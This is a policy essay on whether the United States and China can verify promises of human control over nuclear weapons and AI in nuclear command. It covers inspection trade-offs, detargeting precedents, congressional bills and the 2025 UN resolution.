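Neither the United States nor China can confirm that the other keeps people in control of its nuclear weapons. Even if every nuclear-armed state promised human control, "there is no simple way to verify these commitments", according to an article in War on the Rocks. A check thorough enough to confirm human control would also show a rival how to disable the forces inspected. Weaker checks are possible, but whether they would be enough depends on the promise. A government has little reason to break a promise that only people may order a launch. It would have more reason to break a promise to keep AI out of early warning, and its rival would probably not notice.

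### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Satellites can photograph missile silos, which take months to build, and inspectors can measure weapons up close. Fujimoto and Benz write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

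There is no comparable way to check AI. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, "Software leaves nothing to weigh or count." Even with a complete copy of a model, researchers cannot yet produce evidence about its future behaviour that experts everywhere would accept.

An armed force can also replace software in minutes. An inspector who approved a warning computer in the morning could not know what it was running that afternoon. Human control also depends on whether officers have time to question a machine's advice and feel free to reject it, which nobody can learn from reading code.

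A country that promised to keep AI out of a system would have to prove that none was there. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verification of AI rules into two tasks: confirming that declared systems are what their owner claims, and ruling out undeclared ones. They consider both eventually achievable for the most advanced AI, because developing it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. But a program that classifies radar tracks might run on a single server. Monitoring the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI, which Help Net Security describes as a place to begin, could easily miss such a program and would not show where an armed force used a model after training it.

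### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so, because the access that reveals cheating can also help the other side win a war or an arms race. This would explain why countries don't let inspectors go wherever they like. Such access would remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why agreements are rare. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep to the agreement.

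Their model expresses the need for transparency as an inequality. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a country will not cheat in secret if:

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side could offer for compliance, which the cheater would lose if caught. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying to get it. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

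Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 20 to the cheater, the other side needs a 12.5% chance of detecting the effort to deter cheating. If it is worth 40, the other side needs a 62.5% chance. If it is worth 5, cheating is not worthwhile even with no monitoring.

A promise that only people may order a launch resembles the last case, at least for a government that trusts its crews. A government would gain more from using AI in early warning, because it could detect an attack faster or more reliably. Outsiders would have almost no chance of discovering that the AI was in use.

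The problem may be even worse than in the model. Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides immediately learn when an effort to arm succeeds, but a country could use hidden warning software for years without its rival finding out. If success stayed secret unless the monitoring side detected it, the 12.5% in the first example would become 30%.

The danger of monitoring depends on what other secrets a country keeps in the same place. Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him personally, so inspecting it would have helped anyone planning to overthrow him. The danger was real, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

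The same problem is severe for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). To confirm that a person must approve a launch, inspectors would need to know who can give the order, how it reaches the crews and what happens if the usual links fail. An attacker would want the same information, and China has more to fear from revealing it because its arsenal is smaller. If China refused access for this reason, the United States could mistake the refusal for proof of cheating, as it did with Iraq.

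Some agreements avoid the trade-off because each side can monitor the other without its help. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. But satellites cannot show what software a command post uses. To find out on its own, a government would have to recruit a spy or break into the network, and the other side could mistake the intrusion for preparations to attack.

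The INF Treaty shows that a narrower check can help. In the first round of negotiations, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed giving inspectors access to one missile factory, where a sensor could detect banned missiles as they left but would not reveal the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the check was good enough.

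### Seven ways to check

The table lists seven possible checks on human control, from least to most intrusive.

| Check | What it would show | What it would reveal | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What a government says its rules are | Almost nothing | Yes, in both countries |
| Exchanged descriptions of procedures | How the rules are supposed to work | The outline of the chain of command | No US–China exchange is known |
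| National reviews with shared summaries | That a government has looked for weaknesses | Known faults, if the summary is too detailed | The US has ordered a review, but no sharing with China is known |
| Demonstrations on mock systems | That a safeguard can work | Some design methods | Only an idea for US–China nuclear command |
| Records of tests and exercises | How people and machines behaved | Reaction times and readiness | No US–China sharing is known |
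| Cryptographic or hardware proof | Which software a particular computer is running | When the software changes, and perhaps how the system is built | Some parts exist, but no agreed system for NC3 |
| Inspection | The equipment and procedures in place that day | Locations, communications links and weaknesses | Used for missiles, but not for AI in NC3 |

### What governments could tell each other

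Published doctrine cannot prove how officers behave, but it lets a rival see when the rules change. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is public, and the Washington Examiner reported that Trump ordered a revision in June 2026. If the revision weakened the role of human judgment, Chinese officials could ask why. Perry World House points out that some AI testing standards are also public because of the technology's commercial origins, so an agreement could cite them without describing a classified program.

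The two governments could go further by exchanging descriptions of their procedures, including how many people must approve a launch, whether they label advice from software, and what crews do if they lose contact with their leaders. A government could lie, but the lie would have to stay consistent with whatever the other side's intelligence agencies learned over the following years. The descriptions could leave out locations and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study sponsored by the US State Department, proposes confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command, and this exchange would fit that approach.

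A national review is useful even if the other side does not believe the results. Each country's own specialists would look for ways that a software fault or a cyberattack could cause a mistaken launch, and its armed forces would fix any problems the specialists found. Congress ordered an independent review of the safety and reliability of American nuclear weapons and command systems in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. To share the results safely, a government could describe the types of fault its specialists had looked for and confirm that it had dealt with any they found. It would have to leave out unrepaired faults, because the other country could exploit them.

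### What they could show each other

Engineers could demonstrate a safeguard on a mock system without opening a real command post to the other side. They might build a simplified launch console and let visiting specialists try to send an order without the required human approval. If the console blocked every attempt, that would show that the safeguard could work, but not that the country had installed it in its real system. The exercise might be most useful for settling definitions, since the two sides would have to decide which actions counted as approval.

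Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, suggest that American national laboratories help run technical dialogues with China. They work at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Its centre for cooperative monitoring would be well placed to build a mock system. There is a precedent for testing methods before reaching an agreement. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests incorporated some of its ideas. Daley (2026) describes this work in *Proving the Negative* and thinks AI will require much shorter cycles.

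Records of exercises would provide the most direct evidence of how officers respond to a machine's false warnings, including how often they rejected them and how long they took. But an enemy could use the reaction times to plan an attack, and the government sharing the records could leave out bad results. Sharing only a pass rate would make planning an attack harder, but it would also make missing results harder to detect.

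The two militaries have made a similar agreement before. In June 1998 each promised to send personnel to observe one of the other's joint training exercises, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). The agreement did not cover nuclear command exercises, which both countries would guard far more closely.

### Proof from the machine itself

A cryptographic check could show that a computer was running a particular program. The owner calculates a short code, called a hash, from the program. The hash changes if anyone alters the program. Each time the computer starts, a secure chip recalculates the hash and signs the result with a secret key. The other side compares this with the original hash. If they match and the chip is trustworthy, the computer started with the original program.

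This shows that the program has not changed, but not what it does. To learn that, the other side would have to examine the program or trust the owner's description. A more advanced method, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model. However, Baker and colleagues give a figure of 803 seconds to prove a single output from a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That is over 13 minutes, nearly half the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The method could work for checking records after an exercise, but it would be far too slow to check each output during an attack.

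Businesses already use some of the necessary chip security features to protect their computers. These features are harder to rely on against a determined government, because the chip's supplier might have built in a secret way around them. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around such technical checks until substantial further research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Neither military would want its rival's monitoring hardware in a nuclear command system, or trust a result that came only from its rival's hardware. Even a perfect proof about one computer would not show that it was the one connected to the missiles.

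Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better technology can also make the security problem worse, and that monitoring helps an agreement less if it also makes espionage more effective. Daley writes about monitoring the development of advanced AI, where even summary reports from a laboratory could reveal how often it runs experiments and when its computers fail. Regular reports from a nuclear command system could similarly reveal when engineers had fixed a fault or when part of the network was down. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate proof of compliance from everything else they collect, and to let the inspected country confirm this. He calls this property "filterability" and says it's still uncertain whether anyone can achieve it against a state.

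Baker and colleagues also consider ways of checking that rely on people, such as interviews, protected channels for whistleblowers, and ordinary intelligence work. These need no new technology. The United States discovered parts of Iraq's hidden weapons programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. But governments select nuclear command staff partly for their loyalty, and neither country would let the other question them freely. Spies may already provide the best information either country has, though a government usually can't reveal what a spy has told it without putting the spy at risk.

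A country might get more immediate use out of hashes and secure chips by applying them to its own forces. Commanders could confirm that nobody had altered their launch software and would not have to share the results.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors who visited a command post could watch officers rehearse an order and check which equipment they used. This would be much stronger evidence than a written description. However, the host could prepare the site for the visit and change the software after the inspectors left. Permanent monitoring would reduce that problem, but it would also give the other country a constant view of how the command post worked.

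Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. American and Chinese negotiators could similarly leave early warning out of an agreement on AI because checking it would require too much access.

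Following the INF example, the two sides could limit inspections to whether a launch signal can reach a missile before a person has closed a physical switch. Unlike a trained model, a simple switch has few hidden states, and nobody can change it with a software update. Inspectors could examine one while covers hid the surrounding equipment. They would still need some assurance that every launcher had the same switch and that no second circuit bypassed it. Inspecting the switch also would not show whether the person using it had relied on a false warning. A check like this could therefore support a rule about launch orders, but it would reveal very little about AI in the earlier stages.

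### Two promises nobody could check

The United States has made nuclear promises without verification before. On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May American and Russian strategic missiles would no longer have targets. As a result, their countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces from day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries", according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994).

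The United States said it had changed its missiles. *Mutual Detargeting*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that three of the four American missile types then carried no targeting information. The older Minuteman III's guidance system needed a constant reference, so the air force set those missiles to ocean targets. But crews could restore the old targets in "seconds to minutes". According to The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort*, outside observers could not confirm what Russia had done, and Russian military leaders said their readiness had not suffered.

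Supporters of detargeting argued that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target. But Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, said that Russian missiles launched by accident would automatically return to their previous targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). If he was right, a default setting that no American could inspect removed the main practical benefit on the Russian side. A promise about AI could fail in the same way if a system normally required human approval but switched to automatic when it lost contact with headquarters.

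Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, made a similar promise in Beijing on 27 June 1998. They said neither country would target the other with strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control". When a reporter asked what this phrase meant, Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, said it covered all missiles under American control but would not be more specific, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998). Asked again, he offered to discuss it later. Ten days after the announcement, the Pentagon said it understood that nobody had yet worked out the details. It also said American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*. The promise therefore required no change to American targeting.

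Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that Clinton claimed the agreement would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. That was wrong, because changing a missile's target does not affect whether it launches. China's practice of storing most warheads apart from their missiles does more to prevent an accidental nuclear strike.

The political results were more substantial. China had refused to make the promise unless the United States also adopted a no-first-use policy. It dropped this condition, and Clinton said he had not changed American policy in return. Jiang said the agreement showed that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. That goodwill did not last, and the two governments now plan their nuclear forces with each other in mind.

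At the same summit, China agreed to procedures that let American officials check that high-technology exports were where they were supposed to be. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, because a visit to find an imported computer usually reveals much less than a visit to a missile base. China could therefore accept verification for exports while leaving its nuclear promise unchecked.

### Is an unverified promise still useful?

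An unverified promise is easiest to defend when neither side would gain by breaking it. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a country wants to arm. They set aside the case in which it does not, because no agreement would be needed. The Lima statement arguably fits the case they set aside, since both governments seem to want people to decide on nuclear use anyway.

A promise can still help, because neither government can be sure what the other wants. If American planners believed that China was about to automate its retaliation, they might prepare to attack its command system earlier in a crisis. A Chinese promise would not rule out automation, but it would give them some reason to doubt it, especially if Chinese officers repeated the promise in their publications and training. A promise would also help officials in each government who wanted to reject a risky proposal, since they could point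 out that their president had already ruled it out.

The 1994 promise suggests such effects can be real. The United States reported changing the settings on its missiles even though Russia had no way to check. Another War on the Rocks article argues that a joint declaration on human control would be easy to accept because countries would not have to give up any capabilities, though critics might call it weak for the same reason. Countries could also revise it as the technology changed.

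However, a government's reasons for keeping its promise could change in a crisis. Leaders who feared that a first strike would kill them might want a machine to retaliate automatically. If they wanted the machine to deter an attack, they would have to tell the enemy about it, which would reveal the broken promise. But if they only wanted to ensure retaliation, they could keep the machine secret, and their rival might not find out until a false alarm set it off. This is a serious gap in an unverified ban on automatic launch, even if neither country has any reason to exploit it today.

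An unverified ban on AI in early warning would be much weaker. A government could break it for ordinary military reasons, without wanting a machine to decide anything, and might tell itself that the software only helped officers see more clearly. Each side would also suspect the other of breaking the ban, so a government that kept its word could worry that it had accepted a slower warning system for nothing.

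The two countries share an interest here that they would not share in a ban on missiles. A faulty warning system endangers its owner as well as its rival, so neither would knowingly use one. The more likely danger is that a government will sincerely overestimate its AI's reliability. Inspectors might miss that mistake because their hosts would believe what they were saying. American and Chinese engineers could do more about it by using invented data to compare their tests for false alarms. Each country could then apply the better tests to its own system in private.

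## Could the commitment be written into law or extended to other nuclear states?

Congress could ban nuclear launches by AI, and a Senate committee approved such a ban in June 2026. A ban would outlast a change of president, but it would bind only the United States. Other nuclear states could join the Lima statement fairly easily if its wording stayed as loose as it is now. Russia is the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that has made no such pledge, and its Perimeter system gives it a reason to resist anything stricter.

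### The Markey–Lieu bill

In 2023 two Democrats, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, proposed to forbid nuclear launches by autonomous AI. The U.S. Senate bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, would have barred officials from spending federal money on using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or attack targets for a launch, unless the system was under "meaningful human control". Four Republican representatives supported the bill, according to The Washington Times (2023), but Congress never passed it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists it as defunct.

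Markey argued for the bill on 15 November 2023, the day Biden and Xi met at Woodside, saying that nothing Xi told Biden was "binding on the next two presidents, which is why you need laws". Later events partly support him. Trump has not repeated the Lima statement, and he has replaced the Biden memorandum on AI in national security. But in May 2026 his administration also promised to keep a human in the loop, although no law required it to. Evidently a principle that is easy to keep can survive a change of president. A law would matter more under a president who wanted to abandon the principle, because he would first have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

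Unlike the Lima statement, the bill defined its terms. It took "meaningful human control" to mean human control over the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of an attack. For "autonomous weapons system", it adopted the Pentagon's definition as it stood on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have loosened the law later by rewriting its own directive. Trump has since ordered a rewrite of that directive, which makes the precaution look sensible.

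The definition also left a gap because it covered only weapons that can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. A dead hand that fired missiles at targets people had chosen years earlier might not have qualified, because it would have controlled only the timing of the launch. The bill would not have restricted software that assessed an attack warning or ranked options for the president either, because such software is not a weapon.

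### What Congress has enacted

The main provision in force is Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, part of a series of annual acts in which Congress sets defence policy and approves spending levels. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three safeguards: that the weapons work properly, that messages from commanders are checked, and that humans must act to carry out a president's decision.

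Section 1638 prohibits nothing and sets no penalty. It opens with praise for AI's potential to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, claims that it keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control". This overstates what the section does, because Congress assumed that the president would make the decision and protected only the human steps that follow it.

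Markey and Lieu have also described Section 1638 generously. In a letter of 15 September 2026, they asked Trump to get Xi to commit China to human control of nuclear launches. According to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control*, they wrote that the United States "already requires" this of itself. A Chinese official could reply that Section 1638 uses "should" rather than "must", and that Xi had affirmed human control over nuclear use two years earlier.

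Congress has written a firmer rule about nuclear weapons before. Every year since fiscal year 2017, it has forbidden the air force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles. In the act for fiscal year 2026, it moved that minimum into the permanent law on the armed forces, so it no longer has to renew it, as FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains. FAS's overview of that act's nuclear provisions lists nothing on AI. A ban on AI launches could also start as a provision in one year's act and become permanent once nobody objected to it.

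The recent acts have done more to keep Congress informed about autonomous weapons in general. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces how the reporting duties have grown. Since the act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon has had to brief Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomy. The next year's act required annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves, and the act for fiscal year 2026 requires written notice whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's review process. If the Pentagon used a waiver to hurry a nuclear-capable drone into service, the defence committees should hear of it within 30 days. Early-warning software would not trigger these duties, because it isn't a weapon.

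### The bills of 2026

Several members of Congress took up the subject again in 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would bar AI from nuclear launch decisions, fully autonomous killing and domestic mass surveillance, as reported in Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a broader nuclear ban in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would also keep AI out of decisions on nuclear targets.

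The most promising text for writing the commitment into US law is in the Senate's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted a framework on military AI written mainly by two senior Democrats. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the framework would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

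This would be a real prohibition, but its scope would depend on what counts as using AI "for" a decision. On a broad reading, a president who relied on an AI-generated warning would be using AI for the decision to launch. The Pentagon would almost certainly prefer the narrow reading, under which the law would prohibit only letting a machine make the decision itself. Congress could settle the question by stating whether the ban covers advice and warning. If it doesn't, the law will have much the same gap as the Lima statement.

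The bill's progress has been less promising. The committee approved it by 18 votes to nine, with Slotkin and Gillibrand among the opponents, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). They may have had reasons unrelated to AI, since the bill covers more than a trillion dollars of spending. On 14 July an attempt to bring it before the full Senate failed because it received only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 27 July senators were still considering whether to take up the bill.

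The House of Representatives' version deals with autonomous weapons in less detail. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and they could easily drop or weaken the nuclear ban. But the defence act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, so supporters can try again if this attempt fails.

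### What an American law would change

A statute would help most inside the American government. An officer or lawyer who opposed an automated launch system could cite it, and Congress could refuse to fund the system. A president might object that Congress was interfering with his powers as commander-in-chief, but that objection would be weaker than it is against most limits on nuclear use, because the law would keep the decision with the president rather than a machine.

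Congress could also do some of the checking that China cannot. Members of the defence committees and their cleared staff can question officials about secret systems without revealing them to an enemy. They could require the Pentagon to certify each year that no software can issue a launch order, and call witnesses if they doubted the certification. China would still have to trust American oversight, but it would see the law, any attempt to repeal it, and at least some of the debate over it.

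China might not be impressed, because the same Senate bill would authorise two new theatre-range nuclear weapons, which are intended for regional wars. Chinese planners would probably pay more attention to those weapons than to a ban on something the United States had said it would never do.

### Is there a Chinese equivalent?

China has published no law that specifically forbids AI from launching nuclear weapons. The nearest legal provision is in its constitution, which places the armed forces under the Central Military Commission and makes the chairman responsible for the commission's work. Together with published accounts of how alert orders pass down from the commission, this reserves the launch decision for people, but neither source addresses what software may do before or after that decision. The government's 2025 white paper addresses the subject more directly, but it is a policy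 statement and does not single out nuclear weapons.

China's legislature could pass a matching ban, which would send a clear signal to the country's forces and engineers. But the ban would constrain China's leaders much less than an American law would constrain a president. The Communist Party controls the legislature, and Xi leads both the party and the military commission, so he could have the law changed without winning over an opposing party. No independent Chinese body could publicly question the armed forces about their compliance.

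The United States should not make its own law conditional on a Chinese one. The law would guard against an American mistake whatever China did, and if each country waited for the other to pass identical legislation, neither would pass any.

### The British and French pledge

In 2022, before the Lima statement, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made the pledge at a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Like the Lima statement, it was political, but it also covered warning, advice and the carrying out of orders.

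The United States then tried to get other states to adopt this wording. The first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, from February 2023, asked all states to accept almost exactly what the three countries had promised. The State Department later removed that passage because other countries wanted more discussion, but the Markey–Lieu bill preserves it.

In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul. The blueprint repeated the three countries' formula on nuclear weapons. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint, though it affirmed the shorter sentence in Lima two months later. Russia did not endorse the blueprint either.

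At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the governments present endorsed the final declaration, and the United States now joined China in not endorsing it. The Trump administration repeated the principle of human control over nuclear weapons three months later, so its refusal to sign a long list of principles on military AI does not mean that it rejects that one. But the refusal makes these summits a poor place to strengthen a commitment between the two countries.

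### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This demand goes well beyond the Biden–Xi statement made in Lima because it covers the whole system, not only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

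No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those that abstained. Three of the opponents had promised in 2022 to keep human control over every critical action, so their votes can't be read simply as votes against human control.

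Britain and France opposed the resolution on nuclear command, but they neither opposed nor abstained on another resolution, on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to five with the United States and Russia against. They must therefore have objected to something in the nuclear text itself. The American vote on nuclear command is usually explained by Trump's dislike of international rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes that vote as consistent with an American warning about "a global governance regime", though the American delegation gave the warning when objecting to the general resolution.

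Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence probably had two reasons to object to the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution begins by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it demands human control only "pending" that elimination. These governments often reject texts framed in this way. They may also have disliked seeing countries without nuclear weapons set rules for their most secret systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian policy institute ORF, lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's main limits.

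Russia might also have objected to human control itself, since it has argued elsewhere that such terms lack a clear definition in international law. China abstained, as it had on autonomous weapons in 2023. Voting against human control a year after Lima would have been awkward for Beijing, but voting in favour would have meant accepting human oversight of its warning and communications networks, which it has never promised.

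The resolution is not legally binding, but it may still be useful to the countries that supported it, because they can ask the nuclear states every year what they have done about it. RSIS also regards it as a platform for further discussion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference could have given the subject more weight, since all five recognised nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty. But the conference needs every member's consent to adopt a final document, and the 2026 meeting failed to agree on one, as did those in 2015 and 2022. Any wording on AI in the drafts therefore lapsed.

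### Comparing the legal forms

Four kinds of international agreement could follow the Lima statement. They differ in how strongly they bind governments and how many people can block them.

| Route | What it would bind | Who could block it | How a government could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | The five governments, politically | Any one of the five | Change its policy |
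| UN General Assembly resolution | Nobody, legally | Only a large group of members | Ignore it |
| US–China executive agreement | Both countries, legally if they intend it to | Either leader; Congress could refuse money | Withdraw, or stop complying |
| Treaty needing Senate consent | Every country that ratifies it, legally | More than a third of the senators voting, or any other party | Withdraw under its terms |

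The joint statement would be the quickest option. The five governments, including China and Russia, issued one in January 2022 affirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its leaders then made repeated nuclear threats. A commitment to human control would be easier to keep, because a government can threaten nuclear war without letting a machine decide whether to launch.

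A treaty would be the strongest form of the commitment on paper, but also the hardest to get. The United States and China both signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but neither has ratified it. Republican senators would be reluctant to accept a treaty with China that nobody could verify. Treaties can also lapse. New START expired in February 2026, leaving no legal limits on American and Russian strategic forces, as Senator Markey's office complained at the time.

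An executive agreement looks more practical, because a president can make one without the Senate's consent. The United States and the Soviet Union set a close precedent in 1971, when they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each side promised to maintain its own arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to improve them as it saw fit. Each also promised to tell the other at once about an accident that could start a nuclear war. The agreement did not provide for inspections.

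Washington and Beijing could adapt that model by promising to keep people in control of launch orders and to warn each other if software in a nuclear system failed dangerously. The second promise would connect the human control principle to the new channel for AI incidents, which currently has no stated link to nuclear weapons. The agreement could also require annual meetings, which the Lima statement does not.

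Under American law, a president needs a treaty or an act of Congress to make an agreement that would limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. A promise that people will give launch orders probably wouldn't require either, because it restates existing policy. A ban on AI in early warning might, and senators who opposed it would have grounds to demand a vote.

Making the commitment legally binding would not fix vague wording, however. If the two countries copied the Lima sentence into a treaty, they would be legally bound to maintain "human control" but still free to decide what it meant. A political statement with clear rules on automatic launch would constrain them more.

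### Would adding Russia help?

*Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*, from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argues that ideally every nuclear state would take part. Russia matters most, because it and the United States hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, including nearly all the warheads on high alert. Russia is also the country best known for automating part of its nuclear retaliation.

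As far as outsiders know, Russia has not abandoned Perimeter. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces told a Russian newspaper that the system was still on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the "dead hand" during an online quarrel with Trump, who responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines. Perimeter has some value to Moscow as a way to frighten opponents, even if it never operates, and Moscow would lose that value by promising to give it up.

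Russia could still affirm the Lima sentence without changing Perimeter. By most accounts a duty officer takes the last step, so Moscow could say that a human already makes the decision. American negotiators might dislike that argument, but they have never asked China to rule out such a system. A five-country statement using the Lima wording seems possible. The other four countries have already made pledges at least as strong, so only Russia would have to make a new one.

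Russia's agreement would have some value. Chinese officials would no longer have to worry that a promise to Washington would distance them from Moscow, a concern Sullivan considered an obstacle before Lima. Other governments could also cite Russia's own statement if Moscow ever boasted that its missiles could launch without a human decision.

Including Russia would first cause trouble over definitions. If the United States and China tried to agree that a leader may not decide in advance to use nuclear weapons by switching on an automatic system, Russia would have to explain its Perimeter system or refuse. In a three-way negotiation, its refusal could stop the other two from agreeing. Russia could also tie the subject to Ukraine or American missile defence. China might suspect that a three-way forum on human control would turn into the three-way talks on nuclear reductions that it has always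 rejected, as The Korea Times noted after the Shenzhen summit.

There is a case for accepting these risks, because the limits that matter most to the United States and China concern how each would interpret the other's conduct in a crisis over Taiwan, and Russia need not take part in setting them. American planners would still have to consider Russian and Chinese forces together, and China may hesitate to accept detailed limits that Russia does not. The dialogue on nuclear risks promised in Shenzhen would be a reasonable place to offer Russia the existing sentence, while Washington and Beijing worked out its meaning separately. If Russia refused, the sentence would still apply between the United States and China, as it has since 2024.
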